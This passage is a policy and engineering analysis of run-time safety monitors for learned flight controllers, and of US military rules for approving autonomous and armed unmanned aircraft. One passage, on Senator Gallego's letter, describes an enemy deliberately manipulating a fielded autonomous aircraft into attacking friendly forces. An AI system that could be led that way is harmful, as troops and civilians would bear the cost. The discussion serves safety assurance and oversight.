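For an aircraft, a state is recoverable if the backup could take over there, stay within the limits, and reach a condition that it can hold indefinitely. In symbols,

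$$C_S = \{x : \phi_b(t;x) \in C_A \text{ for all } 0 \le t \le T, \text{ and } \phi_b(T;x) \in C_b\}$$

Here φ_b(t; x) is the state the aircraft reaches after the backup flies it for t seconds from state x. C_A is the set of states that obey the limits, such as staying above a minimum altitude. C_b is the *backup set*, the states where the aircraft can remain safely for as long as necessary. A quadcopter can hover or land, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup set might be a circle it can fly repeatedly without hitting anything.

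The set depends on the backup as well as the aircraft. A backup that can only climb straight ahead will fail in a valley from which one that can turn could escape. A better backup therefore lets the learned controller operate in more situations.

Engineers can calculate the recoverable states before the flight and store them, or have the monitor simulate the backup's path during the flight. Stored sets need little computing power in the air, but they are very hard to calculate for an aircraft with many state variables. Simulation in flight works better for complex aircraft and new obstacles, but its predictions become less accurate as the recovery gets longer, because small errors in the starting state grow.

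### A worked example with an altitude floor

Suppose the only limit is a minimum altitude, or floor. The aircraft is descending at v metres per second. Its backup takes τ seconds to respond, during which the descent continues at the same rate, and then pulls up with a net upward acceleration of a. The height it loses before levelling off is

$$H = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

If v is 40 metres per second, τ is 0.5 seconds and a is 10 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 20 metres during the delay and 80 during the pull-up, so it is recoverable if it is at least 100 metres above the floor.

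Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, and the learned controller commands the aircraft to keep descending when it is 103 metres above the floor. The backup needs 100 metres to level off, and by the next check the aircraft would be only 99 metres above the floor. The monitor therefore rejects the command, and the backup pulls up at once, levelling off 3 metres above the floor.

That calculation treats v and τ as known exactly. If only a range is known for each, the monitor has to use the worst value in each range, since the proof must cover every case.

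| Uncertainty | Worst sink rate (m/s) | Longest delay (s) | Takeover height above the floor (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Sink rate may be 5 m/s higher | 45 | 0.5 | 124 |
| Delay may be twice as long | 40 | 1.0 | 120 |
| Both | 45 | 1.0 | 146 |

With both uncertainties, the backup takes control 46 metres higher, or slightly more than a second earlier. The aircraft loses the use of that airspace even on flights where its sensors are accurate and its response is quick. Any error in the measured altitude adds directly to the takeover height.

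### Switching and barrier functions

A switching design is easy to analyse but abrupt. In the example, the learned controller has full control at 101 metres and none at 99. If the monitor returned control as soon as the aircraft was recoverable again, the learned controller might resume its dive and trigger another takeover, and control could switch back and forth rapidly. Many designs therefore keep the backup in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for instance, continues its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground.

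A *control barrier function* allows a gentler correction. It is a number h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A filter based on it picks the permitted command closest to the one that the learned controller wanted:

$$\min_u \; \|u-u_{\text{des}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

The condition limits how fast the aircraft may approach the edge. This limit falls as the aircraft gets closer, and k sets how strict it is.

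If h is the height above the floor, the command is a sink rate, and k is 0.25 per second, the aircraft may descend at up to 25 metres per second when it is 100 metres above the floor and at up to 10 metres per second when it is 40 metres above. At 40 metres, a command to descend at 20 metres per second is reduced to 10, and a command to descend at 8 goes through unchanged. The aircraft keeps getting closer to the floor without crossing it.

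Barrier filters often intervene earlier than switching designs. With these settings, the filter would begin to slow a descent of 40 metres per second at a height of 160 metres, whereas the switching design did not act until 100 metres and then pulled up at full strength. This simple version of the filter also assumes that the aircraft can change its sink rate immediately. For a real aircraft, engineers have to choose h so that the required correction never exceeds what the controls can deliver, and finding such a function is usually the hard part.

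Minimal correction can also interfere with a good learned controller. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways of protecting small drones that had learned to keep apart when satellite navigation errors made their positions uncertain. Using a barrier condition to correct the drones' commands produced no measurable improvement in safety. Giving the learned controller the worst-case positions as input, without correcting its commands, reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%.

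Both methods used the same worst-case estimate. The barrier checked only one step ahead, so it overrode manoeuvres that took several steps to resolve a conflict. This is stronger evidence against barriers with a short lookahead than against run-time assurance as a whole, because a monitor that simulates a full recovery checks much further ahead. But the method that worked lacks the independence from the learned controller that makes a monitor attractive. It relies on that controller to respond well to the altered input, which may be unlike the training data.

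### The role of ASTM F3269

ASTM International, a standards organisation, published this architecture as a standard practice, F3269, in 2017. The first version covered unmanned aircraft with functions too complex to assure by conventional means. The 2021 revision applies to aircraft more broadly and includes the term "run-time assurance" in its title. It gives developers and authorities common names for the parts: the complex function, a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions, a switch, and an input manager that supplies the monitor with data.

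This division helps with the certification problem described in the previous section. If a crash would be catastrophic, a developer can apply the most demanding assurance work to the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which are conventional software with traceable requirements. The learned controller can then meet a lower assurance standard, although an authority still has to accept the argument for each aircraft.

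F3269 describes an architecture, so it cannot supply the facts that a particular proof needs. The developer must still decide where to put the altitude floor and show that the aircraft can pull up at 10 metres per second squared, because a monitor can follow the standard's structure and still contain a wrong number.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The strongest operational evidence for run-time assurance comes from Auto GCAS, which F-16s have carried since 2014. The system continually projects the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a digital terrain map, plus a buffer. When that path reaches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

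According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off.

In 1995, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out what counted as an unnecessary takeover. They concluded that a takeover would not bother pilots if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the altitude example, uncertainty about sink rate and delay moved the takeover forward by about 1.2 seconds, which is within that limit. If the possible error in sink rate were 10 metres per second instead of 5, the takeover would come about 1.9 seconds early, and a pilot would consider it a nuisance. Better measurements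 therefore make a monitor more acceptable to pilots.

Auto GCAS also must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when the angle of attack is too high. These exclusions are sensible, but a learned controller could make a fatal mistake in any of these conditions. A monitor for an unmanned aircraft would need other protections for them, including one that stops the learned controller from slowing the aircraft so much that the pull-up no longer works.

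A backup system that works well for human pilots may not be enough for a learned controller. Hobbs and colleagues cite a reliability of 98% for Auto GCAS. Suppose that means it prevents 98% of crashes into the ground. This is a very large benefit for trained pilots, who seldom crash that way, but a learned controller that would otherwise hit the ground once in 100 flight hours would still do so once in 5,000.

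### What the X-62A flights tested

The X-62A, the modified F-16 from the dogfight tests, has also carried a barrier-based filter. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flights in September 2024 with a system called Guardrails. It blends the pilot's command with that of a backup, which flies a level 180-degree turn:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_b, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

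Here h measures the margin left before the aircraft becomes unrecoverable. When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has nearly full control, but λ rises to one as the margin runs out, giving the backup full control. The setting β determines how early the backup's influence begins.

The team completed 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits, which included an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet, a boundary around the permitted airspace and a maximum load of four times the force of gravity. In one ten-minute test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several of these limits. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and permitted airspace throughout.

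The aircraft exceeded the load limit slightly, by fractions of a g. The filter's commands stayed within the limit, but the aircraft's response overshot them because the real controls are more complex than the model. The model treated the aircraft as a point, with no wind and no angle of attack. When the pilot pushed against the altitude limits, the aircraft bobbed up and down as control shifted between pilot and backup. Near the altitude floor, Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests, and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack to help prevent this.

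These tests show that such a filter can run on a full-sized fighter and withstand a determined pilot. Singletary is chief executive of a company that develops such software, though the results do report small overshoots and other faults. The pilot was a reasonable stand-in for a faulty controller because the filter does not depend on where a command comes from. But a learned controller could produce commands that no pilot would, such as reversals 50 times a second, and these flights did not test that.

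AI agents have flown the same aircraft in other programmes. With Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard, the aircraft flew under AI control at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a crewed jet, according to Copp (2024), in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. In April 2026 an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. That month, testers also evaluated stronger safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, according to the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Neither release reports how often software limits or people intervened.

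Safety pilots never had to take over on the 21 dogfight test flights, which is encouraging evidence about the learned controllers. But the flights don't show that an automatic backup works, because the backup was a trained human who could look out of the window, and it was never used. The Air Force is keeping people aboard as it expands the work. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) reports that piloted flights have begun on more F-16s that AI agents can control. An unmanned aircraft will have to replace the safety pilot with software, so a test like the Guardrails one is more relevant than a long record without interventions.

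### When the monitor's assumptions are wrong

The safety proof for a monitor applies only while the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's state and the model of the aircraft are both accurate to within specified limits. Run-time assurance removes the need to know how uncertain the learned controller is, but it still requires sound knowledge of the uncertainty in the aircraft's state and dynamics.

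Engineers often predict the region a drone could reach instead of a single path. Baheri and colleagues propose calculating, before the flight, every position the drone could reach within 5 to 20 seconds, given ranges for its speed, its acceleration and the wind. During the flight, the monitor looks up the region for the drone's current state and checks whether it touches an obstacle. Their safety guarantee assumes that the monitor detects every violation before it happens. A gust stronger than the assumed range could carry the drone out of the predicted region.

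Some designs use probabilities instead of fixed ranges. For drones flying through a fast-moving gate, *Learning Safe, Optimal, Real-Time Flight Interaction with Deep Confidence-enhanced Reachability Guarantee*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, enlarges the predicted region as the state becomes more uncertain. Its bound on the probability of a collision depends on the errors following a bell curve, where about 0.27% of errors land more than three standard deviations from the average. For other distributions with the same standard deviation, the share can be as high as 11%, so a monitor built for a bell curve could miss about 40 times as many dangerous errors as expected.

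The crash of a YFQ-42A on 6 April 2026 shows how a wrong assumption in conventional software can destroy an aircraft. General Atomics built the jet for the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing semi-autonomous aircraft to fly with crewed fighters. It crashed shortly after take-off from a company airport in the California desert. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a safety review traced the cause to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The crash destroyed the aircraft but hurt nobody. The company changed the software and had resumed flights by 21 May.

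Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* describes this autopilot as a newly designed, high-performance one made for this aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* reports that it is separate from the aircraft's mission autonomy software. The reports do not describe the autopilot as learned, so the crash is not a failure of machine learning. The crash matters here because run-time assurance relies on the lower layers of flight software to carry out a recovery.

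The altitude example shows how an error in weight would affect a monitor. A net upward acceleration of 10 metres per second squared requires lift equal to about twice the aircraft's weight. If the aircraft is 10% heavier than the software assumes, the same lift gives a net acceleration of only about 8.2, and the recovery takes about 118 metres. A monitor that waited until the aircraft was 100 metres above the floor would let it sink 18 metres below the floor, even though the monitor's code was correct. An error in the centre of gravity could be worse, because it changes how strongly the nose responds to the controls.

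If a monitor reads the same wrong weight from the same file as the autopilot, it cannot catch the error, so giving it separate data would help. For example, it could estimate the aircraft's weight from its acceleration during take-off and compare the result with the figure in the autopilot. In the YFQ-42A's case, the last protection for people on the ground did not depend on the aircraft's software, because the company was flying from its own airport in the desert.

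### Whether a safe fallback exists in combat

The case for a backup controller assumes that it has a safe action to take. A civil drone that has lost its data link can usually climb, circle or fly home safely. Critics of run-time assurance for combat aircraft object that an enemy can make each of these the most dangerous choice.

Climbing takes an aircraft out from behind the hills that hide it from radar. Flying home may take it back over defences it has already alerted, and the enemy may be jamming the satellite signals it navigates by. Circling gives an enemy time to aim. If an aircraft circling near an air-defence site has a 2% chance of being shot down each minute, it has about a 45% chance of being shot down within half an hour. Such a circle does not qualify as a backup set, because the aircraft cannot stay there indefinitely. If no other condition qualifies, the set of recoverable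 states is empty, and there are no states for the monitor to keep the aircraft within.

The proof also needs limits on what other aircraft will do. Baheri and colleagues exclude intruders that the operator can neither control nor predict, which would rule out enemy aircraft. A monitor could be designed for the worst manoeuvre an enemy could physically make, but it would then prevent most close combat. Two fighters approaching head-on at 550 miles an hour each close a gap of 2,000 feet in about 1.2 seconds. The X-62A often came that close to its human opponent, though not necessarily head-on, and both sides were following agreed rules.

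Longer-range combat makes prediction even harder. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes AI-flown mock dogfights within visual range as routine, and combat beyond visual range as the next step. At those distances the main danger may be a missile the aircraft has not detected, which the monitor could not include in the predicted state.

Supporters can reply that the monitor should guard only against hazards that do not depend on the enemy, such as terrain, because flying into a mountain is almost never the better choice, even under fire. Auto GCAS works on this principle in fighters, and it returns control as soon as the ground is no longer a threat. The pilot can choose a normal setting or a minimum one, which reduces the buffer for low-level flight but gives less protection. The pilot can also switch the system off.

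I find no good answer to give here on behalf of an aircraft with no pilot and no data link.

Someone has to choose these settings before take-off, when the least is known about the threats, and a setting that suits the flight out may be wrong for the flight back.

Another reply is to provide several backups. An experimental small-drone version of the system evaluates three or more manoeuvres, and a related system that prevents collisions between aircraft evaluates nine. A combat aircraft could be programmed with a climb for peacetime, a low-level escape route and a holding pattern behind a ridge, and use whichever still worked. Engineers could verify each manoeuvre against the terrain in advance. But the choice between them would depend on a map of enemy positions, and no proof can cover a radar missing from the map. The monitor also becomes harder to verify as the rules for choosing grow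 more complicated.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the monitor's task from protecting the vehicle to protecting the mission. The framework checks whether a high-level command leaves a road vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. An aircraft's monitor could similarly reject a detour that would leave too little fuel to complete a rescue, rather than accept every retreat as safe. But fuel and distance are much easier to predict than an enemy's actions, so this check can show that a mission is still possible but not that it will survive enemy action.

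In the search for the ejected pilot, a poor choice of backup would make a rescue less likely. Continuing the search gave an 80% chance of bringing the pilot home, and turning back gave none. If the backup is to turn back, and false alarms trigger it on one mission in ten, the chance of a rescue falls to 72%. A backup that waited behind a ridge and then resumed the search would delay the search rather than end it, provided that the enemy could not see behind the ridge.

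## Military approval and the case for fielding sooner

When a civil authority refuses to let a drone fly, the usual result is a late delivery or an uninspected pipeline, but a military refusal can lead to deaths. If an unmanned aircraft that might find an ejected pilot has not been approved, a commander has to send a crewed aircraft or leave the pilot there. Military rules therefore allow a named official to accept a danger that engineers have not removed. The argument over faster fielding is about how much that official must know first, and who gets hurt if the official is wrong.

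### Airworthiness and accepted risk

US assessors judge military aircraft against MIL-HDBK-516C, a handbook of criteria for the structure, engines, flight controls, software and other parts. They tailor the list to each aircraft, so they leave out the ejection seat criteria when assessing a drone.

Flight-control engineers usually allow for uncertainty with margins. A common military requirement is a gain margin of 6 decibels, meaning the aircraft would stay stable even if it responded to its controls about twice as strongly as the engineers' model predicts. The margin covers errors in the model without anyone having to list them. But engineers developed such margins for control laws that respond in proportion to their inputs. A neural network can respond very differently in two similar states, so a margin calculated for one flight condition is a poor guide to the margin at a similar one.

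System safety engineers then rate the hazards that remain. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, cites MIL-STD-882E for this work. The standard treats risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. A mishap is catastrophic if, for example, it could kill someone or cause a loss of $10 million or more. The table gives the risk level for a catastrophic mishap, using the example probabilities in the standard's appendix.

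| Probability over the life of one aircraft | Standard's label | Risk level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | Frequent | High |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Probable | High |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Occasional | High |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Remote | Serious |
| Below 1 in a million | Improbable | Medium |

The risk level determines who may accept the risk. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the executive above the programme manager can accept a serious one, and only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one. A representative of the people who will use the aircraft must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

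The standard rates software by how much control it has and how bad the result of an error could be. Like civil certification, it does not use a probability of failure. If software could cause a catastrophe and nothing independent could stop it in time, the developer must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth safety tests. When the possible result is catastrophic, a monitor that can intervene is not enough to reduce this work; the aircraft must have redundant, independent protection against each hazard.

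Reviewers can learn little from a trained network's code, so a developer may be unable to complete the analysis. Under the standard, the developer then records the software's contribution to risk as high, and an official decides whether to accept that risk. A civil applicant who could not provide the required evidence would normally not be approved.

Treating missing evidence as high risk is a sensible precaution, but it tells the official little about the actual risk. A controller that crashes once in 50 flights and one that crashes once in 50,000 could both be labeled high risk if nobody has finished analyzing either.

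### Weapons under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current public text of Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft.

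The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft. A learned controller on a scout drone, or on an unarmed aircraft searching for a downed pilot, needs an airworthiness approval and a system safety assessment but does not need a review under the directive.

For armed systems, the directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic tests that provide sufficient confidence that the system will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries". A fixed set of test scenarios would not satisfy this, because a real enemy changes its decoys, jamming or tactics after watching the first few attacks. The system must also finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for more input.

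Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review if an urgent military need arises. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a provision drafted to require notice of such waivers.

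When the Pentagon released this edition, Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive regulates the design, testing and approval of weapons, so a neural network may fly and aim one if the required officials agree.

Two of the directive's testing rules work against each other for a learned controller. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the autonomy software on new data, because a weapon that cannot adapt may soon be useless against an adapting enemy. After each change, testers must also check that critical safety features still work, and a large enough change to the algorithms or the expected enemy countermeasures requires a new senior review. The directive gives no measure of how far a network's behaviour may shift before a retrained version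 counts as substantially different.

### Confidence without a number

The word "uncertainty" does not appear in the directive's policy, testing and review rules. They require "sufficient confidence", a judgement that people make about a system after testing it. A controller could therefore meet this requirement without reporting any confidence itself, and reporting 99% confidence on every turn would not be enough to meet it.

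| Document | How it deals with uncertainty | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| MIL-HDBK-516C | By implication, through design criteria and margins | The service's airworthiness authority |
| MIL-STD-882E | As the probability of a mishap, or for software as the amount of analysis and testing required | The official whose rank matches the risk level |
| Directive 3000.09 | As "sufficient confidence", with no figure | Three senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt |

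The absence of a figure is partly deliberate. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". The same reasoning applied in the search for the ejected pilot, where the most cautious controller always turned back. A single limit for every weapon would be too strict for some missions and too loose for others.

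The directive makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it sets no thresholds itself. A military standard on uncertainty could fill part of this gap without fixing one limit for all weapons. It could require developers to define the event they are predicting, as for a certifiable alarm, and to check calibration under jamming and deception. The approving official would still choose the acceptable risk, but would know which event the predictions refer to and how well calibrated they are under those conditions.

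### The case for speed

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives an example of the risks of crewed flight. The United States lost an F-15E over Iran on the night of 2 April 2026. The operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people, many of whom must have been at risk themselves. No rescue would have been needed if the F-15E had been unmanned.

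The best argument for fielding sooner is that delay also causes casualties, because crews keep flying missions that an unmanned aircraft could have taken over while testers continue to examine it. Testers see the accidents that an immature system causes, but nobody attributes the loss of a crew to a late approval.

A rough calculation shows when fielding an early version would save lives overall. Suppose crews fly 10,000 dangerous sorties a year in two-person aircraft, and one sortie in 2,000 ends with the loss of the aircraft and both people aboard. Unmanned aircraft could fly half of these sorties, which would save five lives a year. Suppose also that the early version makes a mistake that kills two friendly troops or civilians once in every 2,500 sorties. Over 5,000 sorties, it would kill four people, so early fielding would save one life overall. If it made such a mistake once in 1,000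 sorties, it would kill ten people, five more than it saved. The break-even rate is one mistake in 2,000 sorties.

The benefit depends on unmanned aircraft replacing crewed ones. If commanders instead use them to fly 5,000 additional sorties, crews face the same danger as before, though the extra missions may have military value. The calculation also assumes a known rate of fatal mistakes, and finding that rate takes testing.

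Supporters of earlier fielding also argue that use in the field produces data no simulator can. A simulator contains only the jamming and deception that its designers thought of, and an enemy will use others. CSIS concludes that "Indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", pointing out that Russia is already using fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from each engagement.

But CSIS wants the United States to gather this experience in its own training and exercises, and the directive does not count use in testing, exercises or experiments as fielding. The argument from learning therefore supports flying learned controllers sooner and more often against people trying hard to defeat them. It gives less support to sending them into combat before those flights are complete. Combat data also have gaps, because commanders tend to send a new aircraft where they expect it to succeed,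 and the flight record may be lost if the aircraft is shot down.

Pentagon leaders have adopted the case for speed. In the department's AI strategy of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. In September, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and complained that war was changing faster than the process to support it (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The project team wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

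A memorandum on weapons for shooting down drones requires approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials must give written reasons for a refusal, and if they do not act within 30 days, the applicant notifies the Defense Secretary's office. They can grant temporary or conditional approval when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. Defense Secretary Hegseth later issued a revised version, which Vincent (2026) covered on 10 November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

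These rules do not apply to unmanned aircraft in general, but conditional approval would suit a learned controller. An official could approve flights over empty sea in good weather, for instance, and extend the permission as evidence accumulated. The rule on reusing safety reviews would need more care. It bars military services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Retraining changes weights throughout a network, and nobody can tell by looking at them whether the change has created a new risk.

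### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The memorandum requires national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but it also requires rigorous testing and AI systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

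Under the memorandum's definition, a robust system must keep up its performance in a variety of circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is demanding because a learned controller's training is least likely to help in those conditions. The memorandum does not explain how a developer could provide assurance there, but it did order officials to submit standard testing methods for review within 120 days.

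The deadline for the new directive was 3 September. Searches up to 4 December 2026 found no revised text from the Pentagon. An unpublished revision may exist, but there is no public basis for saying what it changed. The presidential memorandum also promised a classified annex, which may contain further instructions.

People outside the Pentagon disagree about what a revision should do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, wants to update the definitions without replacing them. CSIS would extend the term "autonomous weapon system" to any software that selects and engages targets, including software that directs many aircraft from elsewhere. The review would then cover the program that assigns targets to a group of drones, even if each drone's own controller only flies it where it is sent.

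The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes the doctrine's statement that the speed of war "may require" completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official was describing present practice.

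### Objections and the fight over testing

A week after the presidential memorandum, Senator Gallego's office (2026) published a letter to Hegseth. Gallego fears that a hurried revision will shorten testing and lead to attacks on US troops, allied forces or civilians in host countries. He adds that the United States could lose its bases or its permission to fly over an ally's territory after one such incident. An enemy would therefore have a reason to cause an incident by deceiving a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

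This makes the break-even calculation harder to rely on, because it depends on fatal mistakes happening at a steady rate, as accidents do. An enemy who discovers how to make an aircraft attack its own side can do it again, so a rate of one mistake in 5,000 test sorties might become one in 50. Losing a base also hampers every later mission flown from that region, including crewed ones.

Gallego asked for an answer by 26 June. His strongest question is how the department will prevent deliberate manipulation while it speeds up adoption, since ordinary reliability tests do not measure how vulnerable a system is to manipulation.

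Congress may settle part of the argument by law. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would require reviews before development and before fielding. It sorts weapons by the risk to life if they fail, either little to none or moderate to high. Each verification would be valid for three years. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions, would have to ensure that each covered system works against adaptive adversaries.

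The bill also allows for faster fielding. Its stated policy is to use autonomy as far as practicable. It would replace the three senior approvals with a review by one under secretary, who would consult the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before fielding. Like the directive, it exempts unarmed aircraft. A weapon that nobody continuously monitors could also be exempt if the Secretary found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. That exception creates the right incentive, because a developer would have to compare the autonomous weapon with what troops would otherwise use.

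In June the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee included much of this bill in its annual defence bill, according to Liang. The committee's version would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would be especially useful for learned controllers, because a single squadron may never see a rare fault twice.

Yet the office that would ensure this testing happens is losing resources. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 46 staff, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. If the office had to examine twice as many systems with a third of the money, it could spend only a sixth as much on each. Supporters of the cuts can answer that the armed services run most of their own tests. But the main argument for a separate office is that a service that wants an aircraft soon has a reason to interpret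 doubtful results favourably.

The Senate rules may not become law in this form. *Defense Readout* (2026), a 17 November briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that the House passed its defence bill in July while the Senate's version stalled. The House bill directs the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates its directive, but leaves more of the detail to the department. Committee staff are negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, so the proposal could return with a more powerful sponsor.

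### Risk to the aircraft and risk to people

When supporters of faster fielding speak of accepting risk, they often mean the risk of losing an unmanned aircraft, while Gallego worries about people the aircraft might kill. Both sides can be right about the same aircraft, so a single failure rate does not help settle their disagreement.

Suppose two controllers each fly 1,000 missions. The first loses 40 aircraft and wrongly attacks friendly forces once, while the second loses five and attacks friendly forces four times. A commander with cheap drones and troops nearby should prefer the first, even though the second would look far safer in a table of total failures, with nine to the first's 41.

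MIL-STD-882E can also hide this difference. It puts a death and a $10 million loss in the same severity class, so an expensive drone that crashes in an empty desert counts as catastrophic, just as one that kills a soldier does. An official with the same level of authority can accept either risk, but has much better reason to accept the risk of losing only the drone.

Different rules also cover different dangers to people. Directive 3000.09 is meant to prevent unintended engagements, such as an armed drone firing at the wrong vehicle, while airworthiness and system safety authorities are responsible for the risk that the same drone collides with the fighter beside it. A single error by a learned controller, such as misjudging another aircraft's position, could cause either accident, and no one review is certain to examine both.

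The people at risk also differ in how far they have consented to it. A fighter pilot who flies with an unmanned aircraft has been trained for the danger and can report problems. Soldiers on the ground may not know that the aircraft overhead flies itself, and civilians have not accepted any risk from it. An official who fields an aircraft early to protect crews transfers some danger from the crews to these people. That can be justified, but the official should have a separate estimate of the risk to each group before deciding.

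Early fielding is easiest to defend when a failure is likely to destroy only the drone. An unarmed drone that searches for a missile battery far from friendly troops may be worth flying even if a tenth of the drones never return. Fielding an armed drone to support troops in contact with the enemy requires strong evidence about whom it will hit, even if the drone is cheap.

### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

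The Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme combines these risks because its jets are meant to carry weapons and fly near crewed fighters. Two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. The YFQ-42A resumed flying after its crash in April 2026. The programme's milestones for late 2026 include an October flight directed by an F-22 pilot and a missile firing.

A flight directed from an F-22 can show that the unmanned aircraft receives and carries out orders, and that a pilot can manage it while flying a fighter. A missile firing can show that the weapon separates cleanly and guides to its target. Neither shows how often the aircraft would misunderstand an order or misjudge a situation over hundreds of missions.

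In public accounts, mission autonomy is fairly clearly separated from flight control. The Air Force has paired Collins Aerospace's mission software with the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's with the YFQ-44A. In 2021 Shield AI bought Heron Systems, the developer of Falco.

The purchase does not show that a descendant of Falco is flying the YFQ-44A. Public descriptions of the programme do not specify which of its functions use trained networks, how the developers trained them, or whether the aircraft estimates its own uncertainty. Calling the aircraft "autonomous" does not imply that it uses trained networks, since engineers can write rules for following a route, keeping formation or searching an area. Outsiders also do not know what failure rates the Air Force has measured or would accept.

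Whether the armed jet needs senior review depends on who selects its targets. If the F-22 pilot selects each target, or a specific group of targets, the jet is semi-autonomous under the directive and needs no senior review, although the testing requirements still apply. This exemption holds even if a learned controller plans the approach, chooses the jet's position and times the shot.

### Whether operators can use confidence reports

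An F-22 pilot directing such a jet has to decide when to trust it, and the policy on human judgement depends on the pilot deciding well. The directive requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status, but it does not require the aircraft to report how likely it is to succeed.

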